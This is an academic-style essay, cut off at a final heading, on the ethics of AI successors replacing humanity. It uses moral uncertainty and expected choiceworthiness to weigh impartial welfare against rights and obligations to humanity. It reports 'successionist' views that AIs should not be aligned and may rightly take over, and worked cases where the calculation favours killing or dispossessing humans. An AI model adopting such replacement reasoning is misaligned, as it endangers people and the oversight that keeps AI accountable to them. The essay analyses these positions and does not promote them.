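# Replacing humanity with AI: how to weigh impartial value against human rights and special obligations under moral uncertainty

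## The choice and the moral theories that disagree about it

Replacement is a future in which AI successors take the place of humanity. It could happen through killing, through humans losing their property and standing and then dwindling in number, or without coercion, as people have fewer children until none remain. Some moral theories favor it because they add up welfare without regard to species, and machines might one day outnumber humans and live better lives. Other theories forbid killing or dispossessing humans however much good would follow, or hold that humans have obligations to humanity that they do not have to other minds.

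Someone who takes both kinds of theory seriously, and gives the additive kind, say, a 40% chance of being true, still has to decide whether to help build successors, and on what terms. This is hard partly because the theories disagree, and partly because an additive theory assigns each future an amount of welfare, while a prohibition has no amount to compare with it. It is far from obvious how to weigh one against the other.

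### Shiller's argument for replacement

Aggregative impartialism, or the impartial theory for short, is the view that we should bring about the greatest sum of value, whoever has it and whatever their species. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues for replacement without requiring a claim this strong. Its argument relies on two assumptions about technology, one moral principle and a point about resources.

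The first assumption is that humans will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way their makers wish, including consciousness, feeling, creativity and friendship. Shiller admits that consciousness is the contested part and only outlines a defense of it. The argument is that if artificial parts can do the work of neurons, a machine built from them could act as people do, and observers would feel considerable pressure to think that it has experiences too. The second assumption is that it will be comparatively easy to leave human defects out of these minds, since they need not inherit them. People age, feel pain, want things they cannot have, and treat each other cruelly because evolution favored traits that helped their ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy.

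The moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle: people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so while giving up comparatively little, even if this changes who those future beings are. The last clause is needed because large choices affect who will exist. Shiller supports the principle with a less controversial one, Future Nonmaleficence, on which people should not improve their own lives if doing so lowers the well-being of later generations by far more. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to heat the planet for profit accepts something like this, even though many of the people who suffer from the heat will owe their existence to the policy that caused it.

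Shiller relies on that oddity to argue from the second principle to the first. Suppose a policy brings a worse-off generation into being, and its members have lives worth living. The policy has made none of them worse off, since they would not otherwise have existed. The complaint against it must therefore be that it selects a lower level of well-being where a higher one was available. But someone who passes up a chance to create a much better-off generation does the same thing. Shiller also raises a practical worry about accepting a duty not to harm the future without a duty to benefit it. Almost every policy with distant effects has some bad ones, so such a duty could bar policies that are good on the whole.

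Land, energy and raw materials are finite. If a given stock of them would sustain much more well-being in artificial lives than in human ones, the beneficent choice is to have artificial children. Shiller's conclusion, the Artificial Replacement Thesis, is that once such creatures are possible, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and put the resources into creating and sustaining them.

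The thesis is milder than that phrase suggests. Shiller rules out suicide and forcing the change on living people. Humanity would die out through generational replacement, or through each generation being much smaller than the last. Because the Future Beneficence Principle applies only when the present generation would sacrifice little, the last humans would have to live in reasonable comfort. Shiller also leaves open whether anyone has a duty to bring this about, and allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may give people the final say over what kind of children they have. The impartial theory has none of these limits, and would favor killing everyone quickly if that produced more total value than letting humanity die out gradually.

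Shiller answers most objections by arguing that artificial creatures could be designed to meet them. If struggle and imperfection make a life better, makers could build in the right amount of both, and it would be a strange coincidence if human lives already contained the ideal amount. To the suggestion that medicine could perfect humans instead, Shiller replies that starting from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need food and space. To the objection that the world is richer for having humans in it, Shiller replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than people, and that a token number of humans in small communities would preserve whatever value lies in the survival of the species.

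Shiller suggests that sceptics have three natural ways to object. They can deny that artificial minds are possible or that anyone could know they had been created, they can argue that something in humans is irreplaceable, or they can hold that the living owe little to future generations. Shiller calls the first objection very reasonable but precarious, since better science of the mind could undermine it. All three keep Shiller's framing of the moral question, which is about how much good there would be and whether people have reason to produce it. Someone could accept all of Shiller's claims about value and still hold that certain ways of bringing about the better world are forbidden. Someone could also reject Shiller's comparison of attachment to one's species with bias in favor of one's sex or race. Parents who put their own child first do not usually defend this by claiming that the child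 is superior. If humans stand in a similar relation to humanity, the fact that the successors would have better lives does not show that the attachment is a prejudice.

### Who defends replacement now

In 2017 this was a speculative argument in a bioethics journal. By May 2026 its conclusion had enough adherents that the journalist Sigal Samuel reported on them in Vox, in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Samuel calls them "AI successionists". They regard AI as humanity's rightful heir, think that AIs could become our moral superiors, and conclude that it would be wrong to hold AIs down or even to align them with human values. They would hand over the world even if humans went extinct as a result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes such ideas as gaining momentum. At the moderate end it places the writer Daniel Faggella, who opposes the torment and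 destruction of humans but remains open to a digital species replacing them. At the other end it places Way of the Future, an attempt in 2015 to found a religion that worshipped an AI godhead.

The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the label. As Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, sees it, the word picks out only people who want new, autonomous machines to displace humans, and so hides a larger group in Silicon Valley who want "posthumans" to take over but expect to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres draws a second line as well, between a replacement view, on which the biological species should give way, and a coexistence view, on which it should live on beside its successors. Torres doubts that coexistence would last, because humans would be useless to the new rulers and would be using resources the rulers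 could put to other ends. That is a prediction about power, and a defender of coexistence can accept it as a warning without giving up the view that sharing the future would be best. (A related dispute, over what Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls planning to let AIs take charge, concerns authority; humans could lose that and survive.)

### Valuing humans more, and forbidding things

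People who side with humanity make two different kinds of claim, which often sound alike. Some say that humans, or humanity as a whole, have extra value. Others say that there are things no one may do to humans, or things that humans owe one another.

An extra-value view adds up welfare as the impartial theory does, but gives human welfare more weight. Even if each unit of human welfare counted for fifty units of anyone else's, the view would fail to protect humanity if a successor could produce a thousand times as much welfare from the same resources. The same problem arises for any finite weight if the successor's advantage is large enough.

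*Group prioritarianism* (Frank Hong, 2024), the most developed attempt to defend humanity in terms of welfare alone, uses no such premium. It starts from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature so efficient at turning resources into well-being that a utilitarian would have to feed it everything. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had argued in 2020 that digital minds might really be like this. Hong calls such minds "supers", and supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten of them, each with a hundred times the human's well-being. If a population of a hundred humans is replaced one at a time, with ten supers for each human, every swap raises both total and average well-being. Every swap is also an improvement on prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, because ten lives that are each better than the one they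 replace add more good than it did. On all three measures, then, the best world in the sequence is the last one, which has no humans in it.

Hong finds one established family of views that blocks the argument for replacing humanity. On a strong person-affecting view, one world is better than another only if it is better *for* somebody, and no super gains by coming into existence. The drawback is that different populations become impossible to compare. The view therefore gives no reason to replace humanity, but it doesn't make replacement worse than the alternative either.

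Hong's group prioritarianism is meant to deliver that second verdict. It treats the welfare of a group as something that matters separately from the welfare of each member, and gives extra weight to groups that are worse off. The goodness of a world is *g*(*S*) + *g*(*H*), where *S* is the total welfare of the supers, *H* is the total welfare of humans, and *g* is a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly. Once the supers have a great deal, giving additional resources to humans does more good, even though it produces far less welfare. If supers are a thousand times as efficient as humans at turning resources into welfare, the best division gives humans about 0.1 percent of the resources when *g* is the square root, and half when *g* is the natural logarithm.

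So the verdict against replacement is firm, but how much good replacement would lose depends almost entirely on the curve, which Hong leaves open. With a square-root curve and resources counted in percent, the best division scores about 316.4 and giving the supers everything scores 316.2, so complete replacement would lose one part in two thousand of the achievable good. With a logarithmic curve, the loss is unbounded, because the logarithm falls without limit as a group's welfare approaches zero.

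Hong also has to specify what counts as a group. If adding groups could by itself improve the world, people could improve it by splitting one contented population in two and mildly oppressing one half, since two moderate totals under a concave curve can add up to more than one large total. To avoid this, Hong treats worlds that contain different groups as incomparable. This removes any reason to create supers in the first place, but it also implies, as Hong concedes, that forming a new group by oppression would not make the world worse. The main result, that a world of supers alone is worse than a mixed world, then holds only if an extinct humanity still counts as a group, with a welfare of zero. Otherwise, the two worlds contain different groups and are incomparable.

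This theory differs from utilitarianism, but it is still a theory about how good outcomes are. Hong assumes throughout that what people ought to do depends only on how good the consequences are, but grants that there may be other reasons not to replace humanity. One kind is a reason to preserve something valuable rather than replace it with something more valuable, for which Hong cites G. A. Cohen, Jacob Nebel and Samuel Scheffler.

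### What a constraint is

The other way of siding with humans concerns acts and duties. A gang is about to murder five people, and you can stop it only by murdering an innocent bystander. If murders are simply bad events to be minimized, you should murder the bystander. Someone who says you may not is relying on a constraint, which prohibits a type of act even when breaking it would prevent more acts of the same type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* mentions the familiar example that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, even to save more innocent people. No amount of good can override an absolute constraint, but a milder one can be overridden if enough is at stake, perhaps when a million lives depend on one killing.

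Constraints are agent-relative, meaning that they give different people different aims. A constraint against murder requires you to ensure that you do not murder and the gang to ensure that it does not, but it gives nobody the shared aim of keeping the number of murders down. Special obligations are agent-relative in a different way. Each father, for example, should look after his own children. If humans owe more to humanity than to other beings, they have a reason to protect the species, and a newly built AI or a visitor from another planet might not share that reason.

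The murder case also shows that the prohibition on murder is not a measure of how bad murders are, which is why it does not come with a quantity of value. If each murder has a badness of *d*, five have a badness of 5*d*, and minimizing the total means committing one murder to prevent five. A larger *d* doesn't change this, because it makes both options worse in the same proportion. If *d* is infinite, one murder is as bad as five, so comparing the totals gives no reason to refrain from committing the one.

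A more careful attempt assigns the number to the agent's own act. Suppose that my committing a murder now counts against my options a hundred times as heavily as a murder by someone else. This gives the right answer for five victims, but it permits killing once there are more than a hundred, which an absolute constraint never does. The approach looks more promising for a milder constraint, because the point at which the constraint gives way indicates its weight against other considerations *within the same theory*. But the statement "do not kill" doesn't determine how a breach of the constraint, if there is one, compares with a loss of welfare as the impartial theory counts it, and a person who also gives some credence to the impartial theory needs that comparison.

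### Credence, choiceworthiness and scales

Credence is degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a given moral theory. On the impartial theory, those reasons all come from the sum of value. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the number assigned to an option can also reflect agent-relative considerations, such as who is acting.

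An option is *appropriate* if it is the right choice given one's moral uncertainty, even if the true moral theory requires something else. Uncertainty about facts can create a similar gap between the sensible choice and the best one. In an example of Frank Jackson's that the encyclopedia retells, a doctor can treat a skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it, or with B or C. One of those two will cure the patient completely and the other will kill them, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The doctor should prescribe A, knowing that it is not the best drug. The example shows that an option can make sense even if nobody thinks it is the best, though philosophers dispute whether moral uncertainty calls for the same kind of caution.

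How far such reasoning can go depends on what information the theories provide. An ordinal theory ranks options but does not specify how far apart they are. An interval-scale theory also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps. For example, a rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 20, and remains so when converted to Fahrenheit, though 20 degrees is not meaningfully "twice as hot" as 10. Similarly, multiplying all of an interval-scale theory's scores by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the theory unchanged.

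Multiplying all of one theory's scores by a thousand doesn't change the theory's content, but it makes that theory dominate when its scores are added to another's. Adding scores across theories therefore requires an intertheoretic comparison, a judgment of how much is at stake on one theory compared with the other, and neither theory provides one. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020), the standard book on the subject, has separate chapters on ordinal theories, which only rank options, interval-scale theories, which also measure the differences between options, and intertheoretic comparisons. MacAskill and colleagues argue that no single procedure is correct, because the right way to act under moral uncertainty depends on how much of this information one's theories contain.

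### A worked case

Suppose a government, or whoever else is in a position to decide, has four options.

- **Kill.** Humans are killed and successors take their place.
- **Displace.** Nobody is killed, but humans lose what they own and dwindle away.
- **Share.** Successors exist, and humans keep their rights and a protected share of resources.
- **Humans only.** Nobody builds successors.

The decision-maker gives some credence to three theories: the impartial theory, the special-obligation theory and the rights theory. Under the special-obligation theory, which is agent-relative, humans owe humanity more than they owe other beings. The rights theory includes a constraint against killing or dispossessing humans.

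| Option | Impartial theory | Special-obligation theory | Rights theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | 100 | 0 | last |
| Displace | 98 | 10 | third |
| Share | 90 | 80 | equal first |
| Humans only | 10 | 100 | equal first |

The numbers are illustrative, and a reader who finds them unfair to a theory can change them and see what follows. They also depend on Shiller's first assumption. If the successors had no experiences at all, Kill would presumably rank last even under the impartial theory.

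A simple way to read the impartial column is to suppose that a world run entirely for successors is worth 100, a world run entirely for humans is worth 10, and value rises in proportion to the resources that successors control. Share then leaves humans with about a ninth of all resources. Displace loses two points because the dwindling humans use a little over two percent of resources before they are gone. This ten-to-one advantage for successors is much smaller than Hong's thousand-to-one, which would put Humans only at 0.1. On an interval scale, the relative sizes of the gaps are what matter. Moving from Kill to Share loses 10 points, and moving from Share to Humans only loses 80. An impartialist therefore has a reason to prefer killing to sharing, but a much stronger reason to prefer sharing to having no successors.

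For the special-obligation theory, the large gap is instead between Share and Displace, which scores 70 points lower. Share scores 80, 20 points below Humans only, because humanity gives up most of the future and takes on some risk. That score assumes that the protection holds. If Torres is right that successors would soon find humans in the way, it should be lower, perhaps much lower. This theory also makes trade-offs, and does not rule out killing some humans when that is the only way to save humanity.

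The rights theory differs in both respects. It is ordinal, so it ranks Displace above Kill but doesn't specify how much better Displace is. The scores 4, 4, 2, 1 would represent the ranking correctly, and so would 1, 1, 0 and minus one million. The ranking also doesn't show which options are permitted. The theory forbids both Displace and Kill, but you couldn't tell that from the order alone. It is disputed whether a constraint against killing extends to dispossession, but the case stipulates that this one does. Neither Share nor Humans only violates anyone's rights, so they tie. Unlike the special-obligation theory, the rights theory gives humans no claim to have the future to themselves.

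Let *p* be the decision-maker's credence in the impartial theory, with the special-obligation and rights theories getting (1 − *p*)/2 each. For example, a credence of 0.4 in the impartial theory leaves 0.3 for each of the other two. The easiest assumption is that a point in the impartial column weighs as much as a point in the special-obligation column, but this is a stipulation, as are the scores themselves. The rights theory has no points, so this comparison does not apply to it.

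## Treating the prohibition as a large but finite cost

The simplest way to include the rights theory in the calculation is to assume that, if the theory is true, killing humanity has a very large but finite negative value. The decision-maker multiplies that value by their credence in the rights theory, multiplies the value of the successors' welfare by their credence in the impartial theory, and picks the option with the highest total. This is called maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. MacAskill and colleagues defend it as the default rule whenever theories assign amounts of choiceworthiness that can be compared.

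### Why stakes should count as well as credence

To apply MEC, take an option's choiceworthiness on each theory, multiply it by the credence in that theory, and add up the results:

EC(*A*) = *c*₁ × CW₁(*A*) + *c*₂ × CW₂(*A*) + … + *c*ₙ × CWₙ(*A*)

Here *c*₁ is the credence in the first theory, CW₁(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of option *A* on that theory, and so on. An option is appropriate if no other option has a higher total.

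Weighting outcomes by their probability is the standard way to reason about uncertain facts. In Jackson's doctor example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns 100 to a complete cure, 90 to partial relief and −100 to death. Drugs B and C are each as likely to kill as to cure, so each has an expected value of 0, far below the 90 for drug A, which is certain to give partial relief.

We can assign a probability to a moral theory even though the theory is necessarily true or necessarily false. The thousandth digit of π isn't a matter of chance either, but as MacAskill and colleagues point out, a person who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is a 7. They also argue from people who cannot tell whether their uncertainty is factual or moral. Sophie thinks it wrong to eat any animal that is a person, and she isn't sure whether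 a chicken is one. Her doubt could be about what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or about which attributes make a creature a person, which is a moral one. If the two doubts called for different decision rules, she might have to find out which she had before deciding what to eat, which seems bizarre. Doubts about whether an artificial mind's welfare counts are often mixed in the same way.

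Another of their cases shows why the stakes matter. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare matters a good deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Of her three options, two are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. She should surely choose the third, even though she is certain that it is wrong. Share is in a similar position in the worked case, since neither the impartial theory nor the special-obligation theory ranks it first.

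These arguments are persuasive, but they assume that the sizes are already there to weigh. For the rights theory, somebody has to find them.

### Turning a prohibition into a number

To *consequentialize* a theory is to rewrite it as a ranking of outcomes while keeping its verdicts about which acts are right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of a religious morality consisting of the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist version ranks outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments above those in which the agent breaks one, and requires everyone to bring about an outcome that no alternative outranks. The two theories forbid the same acts. This works only if an outcome includes everything that would be true if the agent acted, including the act itself and who did it.

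Consequentializers usually let the ranking of outcomes vary from person to person because, as the case of the gang showed, counting violations as bad events is not enough. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer an outcome in which two other people break their promises and he keeps his to one in which only he breaks a promise. A bystander has no such reason to prefer the first outcome. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Constraints*, argues that constraints are more plausible in this agent-relative form than as the usual side constraints.

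A constraint against killing can thus enter the sum as a penalty on outcomes in which the decision-maker kills. But the method is designed to reproduce verdicts, and penalties of very different sizes can do that. If a theory contains nothing except the ban on killing and dispossessing, a penalty of 10 on Kill forbids it just as effectively as a penalty of 1,000. The difference starts to matter only when someone averages the theory with a rival. (For an absolute constraint against lying, *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the reformulation as roughly an infinite disvalue on each agent's own lies. Infinite costs cause trouble of their own in an expected-value sum.)

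Threshold deontology, which holds that enough good can override a constraint, offers a way to set the size of the cost. If you may kill one innocent person to save a thousand others, but not to save 999, then your killing someone counts about as heavily as a thousand deaths that you fail to prevent. In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, Kaczmarek and Lloyd use this method to measure a different moral consideration, the strength of a person's right to keep their legs. They ask how many people a runaway trolley would have to threaten before the person was obliged to sacrifice their legs to stop it.

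Applying a threshold of a thousand to Kill requires two more assumptions. The first is that the penalty adds up over victims, so that killing eight billion people weighs as much as eight trillion preventable deaths. This is natural, but a rights theorist could hold that exterminating a whole people is worse than the sum of the murders. The second, which is harder to justify, is that a threshold for saving lives also applies to creating new beings, since Kill creates new beings and saves nobody. A person who would kill one to save a thousand need not be willing to kill one to create a thousand, or a billion.

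### The break-even credence

Suppose for now that the penalty has some definite size. Let *g* be what the impartial theory gains if the decision-maker chooses Kill instead of Share (this has nothing to do with Hong's curve of the same name). Let *w* be what the human-centered theories lose, and let *q* be the total credence in those theories. Kill then has an expected gain of (1 − *q*) × *g* and an expected loss of *q* × *w*. Share wins when the loss is larger:

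*q* × *w* > (1 − *q*) × *g*, which is the same as *q* > *g* / (*g* + *w*).

| Gain from Kill on the impartial theory (*g*) | Loss on the human-centered theories (*w*) | Share wins if credence in the human-centered theories exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 10 | 1,000 | about 1% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 99.9999% |

The last row can describe the same choice as the other rows, with no more at stake for the successors, because multiplying every score in the impartial column by 100 million turns a gain of 10 into a gain of a billion without changing the theory. Whether a 2% credence in the human-centered theories is enough to rule out killing everyone, or a 99% credence is too little, depends on the ratio of *w* to *g*, which neither side's theories determine.

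In the worked case, *g* is 10, since the impartial theory scores Kill at 100 and Share at 90. The special-obligation theory loses 80, and the rights theory loses an unknown amount *r*. With equal credence in those two theories, *w* is the average of the two losses, or 40 + *r*/2, so *w* is 90 when the penalty for violating the constraint is 100. Before any penalty, the expected scores on the stipulated scale are as follows.

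| Option | Credence of 0.4 in the impartial theory | Credence of 0.9 in the impartial theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | 40 | 90 |
| Displace | 42.2 | 88.7 |
| Share | 60 | 85 |
| Humans only | 34 | 14 |

At a credence of 0.4, Share leads even without the rights theory, and a penalty on Kill or Displace can only increase its lead, so the decision-maker doesn't need to know how bad a rights violation is. At 0.9, the result depends on the size of the penalties. The rights theory now has a credence of 0.05, so Share overtakes Kill only if the penalty on Kill exceeds 100, and overtakes Displace only if the penalty on Displace exceeds 74. With penalties of 150 and 50, Kill drops to 82.5 and Displace to 86.2, while Share stays at 85. MEC then recommends dispossessing people instead of killing them. Anyone who relies on a finite penalty to protect humanity therefore needs a high one for dispossession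 as well as for killing.

### Looking for a common scale

All this takes for granted that a point in one column weighs as much as a point in another. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* likens averaging scores that have no common unit to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. Some philosophers conclude that such comparisons are meaningless. Ordinary talk suggests otherwise. MacAskill and colleagues note that we understand the claim that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations only mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous, which compares the strength of a wrong on two moral views. So comparisons are sometimes possible, and the question is whether this pair of theories allows one. (Giving every theory the same range or variance would also produce a scale, but without any regard to what the theories are about.)

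*Common-ground* accounts use something on which two theories agree as the unit for comparing them. Andrew Sepielli once proposed, but has since given up, the view that if two theories agree on the ratio between two gaps in value, they agree on the size of the gaps. MacAskill and colleagues show that this leads to contradictions. Suppose you can save either or both of two people of the same age, each of whom would live nine more years. A utilitarian values a life by its length in years, and a prioritarian values it by the square root of that length. Both theories imply that saving the second person adds as much value as saving the first, so on Sepielli's proposal they agree on how much value each rescue adds. If both people are 16, each rescue adds 9 units for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If both are 64, the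 prioritarian's gain is only about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney looks instead for kinds of reason that theories share. In *Intertheoretic value comparison* (2018), he argues that theories with enough principles in common can often be compared precisely, and that the existence of more distant pairs that resist comparison is no general argument against hedging. The impartial and special-obligation theories seem good candidates for comparison because both value welfare, but there are two ways to match them. Suppose that, on the special-obligation theory, a human has ten times as much reason to benefit humans as to benefit non-humans. One could assume that the theories agree about the welfare of non-humans, in which case the impartial theory gives humans less weight than the special-obligation theory does. Or one could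 assume that they agree about humans, in which case the impartial theory gives non-humans ten times more weight. MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar choice about family and strangers, and regard both positions as coherent. In the worked case, moving from the first match to the second multiplies *g* by ten. With *w* at 90, this raises the break-even credence from 10% to about 53%.

The impartial and rights theories have less in common, but both might hold that saving a life is good, and equally good, when nobody's rights are in the way. One life saved can then serve as a common unit, and the threshold is the number of lives saved needed to justify one killing. We can also express *g* in lives, because Kill beats Share by 10 points, which is the value of the entire human-only future. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that a one-in-ten chance of humanity lasting as long as a typical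 mammalian species would mean an expected 10 to 20 trillion more people. If we take the lower figure, assume that the impartial theory counts a life created as equal to a life saved, and leave the special-obligation theory aside, then *g* is 10 trillion lives and *w* is eight billion times the threshold.

With a threshold of 1,000, the rights theory needs a credence above 56% to block Kill. With a threshold of 100 it needs 93%, and with a threshold of a million only about 0.12%. If humans or their successors could settle other planets, the future might easily be a thousand times larger, and a threshold of 1,000 would then require a credence of 99.9%. These figures are crude, but they show that common ground can produce an answer for someone whose rights theory has a duty of rescue and a threshold. That answer is very sensitive to the threshold, which few people could state to within a factor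 of a hundred.

This is known as swamping, where a theory with huge stakes decides nearly everything even at a low credence. MacAskill and colleagues don't accept it as an objection. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That hypothesis would have dominated any calculation until physicists had examined it, and nobody should have responded by pretending that the end of the world would be less bad. This is a fair reply to someone who simply dislikes the result, but Teller's colleagues agreed on how bad destroying the planet would be. Here the parties disagree about how large the stakes are, and which theory swamps the others depends on the unit used to measure them.

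One could also compare two theories through a third. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Abel, who doesn't know whether pleasure, accomplishment or both have value, but is sure how they would trade off if both did. He can use that rate to compare the theory on which only pleasure matters with the theory on which only accomplishment does. Someone who finds threshold deontology believable could use it to connect welfare and rights in the same way. But MacAskill and colleagues also imagine Beth, who is certain that the two values would be incomparable if both were real, and they consider her beliefs reasonable too. Many defenders of rights think the same about welfare and rights.

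*Universal-scale* accounts do not require agreement between theories. Sepielli has suggested using blame as the measure. If the rights theory is true, someone who killed all of humanity would deserve more blame than almost anyone in history. If the impartial theory is true, someone who chose Share over Kill would strike most people as barely blameworthy. On this scale *w* would be far larger than *g*. But MacAskill and colleagues observe that, for a utilitarian, how much one should blame someone for an act can have little to do with how wrong the act was. An impartialist could forgive the person who spared humanity and still think the decision wasted a tenth of all the value there could have been.

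MacAskill and colleagues prefer to treat choiceworthiness like mass. On one view of mass, each object has its mass independently of other objects, so there could be a world just like ours in which everything was twice as massive. Similarly, they argue, each option has a certain amount of choiceworthiness, so two theories can agree on every ranking of options and on the ratios of the differences between them, while twice as much is at stake on one theory as on the other. "The impartial theory" then refers to a family of theories that differ only in how much is at stake. So does "the rights theory", if it assigns sizes to the differences between options. Comparing the two means deciding how much credence each member of each family deserves, which they would do using the usual methods of ethics, such as intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments.

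This makes the comparison meaningful, if one accepts the metaphysics, but it does little to settle the value of *w*. Suppose the decision-maker is 99% confident that *w* is 90 and gives 1% to a version on which it is a million. MEC uses the average, about 10,000, so the unlikely version lowers the break-even credence from 10% to about 0.1%. A small credence in a high-stakes version of the impartial theory would have an equally strong effect in the opposite direction, so the decision-maker's best guess about the comparison would hardly affect the decision.

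Jennifer Rose Carr has proposed doing without theories. People would instead assign credences directly to hypotheses about how choiceworthy their options really are, and choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* (2022) objects that this does not solve the problem of justification, because that problem is not specific to theories. The worked case supports the objection, since a decision-maker who uses Carr's method must still have some credence that Kill is worse than Share by 1,000 and some that it is better by 10, and needs a reason to choose those figures.

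### Whether the rights theory has a size to find

There may be no scale to find, because a theory that only forbids acts might not assign magnitudes to their wrongness at all. This is a different problem from having magnitudes in an unknown unit. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, calls it the problem of structural diversity. Moral theories differ in the form of their assessments as well as the content. An extreme libertarian morality might only sort acts into permissible and impermissible. In Tarsney's view, even ordinary morality includes constraints, such as the ban on punishing the innocent, that are neither absolute nor multiples of consequentialist considerations.

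Giving the rights theory a penalty is an example of what Tarsney calls structural enrichment, which means adding information to a theory so that it fits the preferred rule. Tarsney describes this as "making things up", but concedes that a charge of arbitrariness is hard to prove, since someone can always give a reason for choosing some numbers over others. The opposite approach discards any information that some theories lack, which here would mean ignoring how much better Share is than Humans only, according to the impartial theory. Tarsney tentatively prefers to work in stages, combining similar theories first and adding the dissimilar ones afterwards.

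In the worked case, this means applying MEC to the impartial and special-obligation theories, then comparing the result with the rights theory's ranking. At a credence of 0.4, the first stage ranks Share first and the rights theory ranks it joint first, so any sensible second-stage rule will choose it. At 0.9, the first stage ranks the options Kill, Displace, Share, Humans only, from best to worst, but the rights theory ranks Displace third and Kill last. The choice then depends on the second-stage rule, which cannot be MEC.

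*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* questions whether anyone should believe a purely ordinal theory. Suppose a theory correctly ranked giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999, and bombing a school, but had no room for the claim that the bombing is *much* worse. That theory would be absurd. The paper suggests that theories that seem ordinal often do have sizes, though imprecise ones, and represents these sizes with ranges. This seems true of the rights theory, whose defenders surely think that exterminating humanity is far worse than stealing its land. If the range for *w* runs from 10 to 1,000, Share beats Kill at any credence above 50% in the human-centered theories and loses at any credence below about 1%. In between, the answer is indeterminate. That gap is wide, but many people's credences would fall outside it, so they would still get an answer.

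### Theories that permit less than the best

Kaczmarek and Lloyd object to MEC for a different reason, which is that it almost never permits more than one option. According to common sense, you may sacrifice your legs to stop a trolley that would kill five people, but you may also refuse. Under MEC, only one of these is appropriate unless they happen to tie, however confident you are in a theory that permits both.

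The rights theory in the worked case has this feature, since it permits both Share and Humans only and ranks them equally. Suppose a decision-maker has 99% credence in the rights theory and 1% in the impartial theory. The 1% breaks the tie, so MEC requires the decision-maker to build successors and hand over most of the world's resources, even though they are almost certain that humanity is permitted to refuse.

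Kaczmarek and Lloyd's remedy is to distinguish reasons that *require* an act from reasons that merely *justify* it. Your right to your own body justifies keeping your legs without requiring you to. On their view, an option is appropriate if its expected justifying strength is at least as great as the expected requiring strength of every alternative. In their example, refusing to give up your legs has a justifying strength of 10 according to common sense and 0.5 according to a demanding utilitarian, which averages to 5.25 when credence is evenly split. Saving the five has a requiring strength of 5 on both theories, so refusing is appropriate. Refusing would no longer be appropriate if there were eight people on the track.

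The same method can apply to Share and Humans only. Suppose credence is split evenly between the impartial theory and a second theory, on which humans have equally strong reasons to share but also a prerogative to keep the world for themselves. Sharing then has an expected requiring strength of 90. Keeping the world has a justifying strength of 10 on the impartial theory, so it needs a justifying strength of at least 170 on the second theory for the average to reach 90. A prerogative with a strength of 100 would be enough for someone certain of the second theory, but with evenly split credence it raises the average only to 55.

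This improves on MEC because it lets confidence in a permission make a difference, but it still needs a common unit. Both of Kaczmarek and Lloyd's theories count five rescued people as 5, which gives them common ground for comparison. But a prerogative to keep the planet is much harder to measure in rescued people than a prerogative to keep one's legs.

### What a weight leaves out

Robert Nozick used the phrase "utilitarianism of rights" for a view that counts respect for rights as part of the good to maximize. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains, this is still consequentialism, since an act is right only insofar as it maximizes such goods. An agent-relative penalty gives the right verdict about the gang, but it makes murder wrong because the outcome ranks low for the killer, whereas on most rights theories murder is wrong because the victims have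 a claim against being killed.

That difference affects who can release the agent from the prohibition. The owners of a right can waive it, and their consent can make a gift of what would otherwise be theft. A penalty on "outcomes in which I dispossess humans" can imitate this with an exception for consent, but only because someone who already understood the right added the exception.

Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel argue that utilitarianism denies people a kind of dignity that only rights can confer. MacAskill and colleagues answer that there could be a version of utilitarianism on which everyone has a right not to be killed and an equally strong right to be saved. This version would rank options just as the ordinary one does, and people would have that dignity. The answer works less well for replacement, because the humans whom Kill would destroy already exist and can hold rights, while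 the successors it would benefit don't exist yet, and it is doubtful that anyone has a right to be brought into existence. This kind of utilitarianism would need some other reason to count the successors' lives against the killing.

A defender of MEC can fairly reply that people who refuse to put a weight on rights still have to act, and that their choices will look as if they had assigned one. But a large enough gain can outweigh any finite weight. At a credence of 0.4 in the impartial theory, a loss of 90 on the human-centered theories leads MEC to reject Kill only while the impartial gain from choosing Kill over Share is below 135. An engineer could raise the gain past that point by designing a successor that used energy more efficiently, and MEC would then recommend killing people who had done nothing to lose their rights.

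## Can a prohibition veto replacement at any credence?

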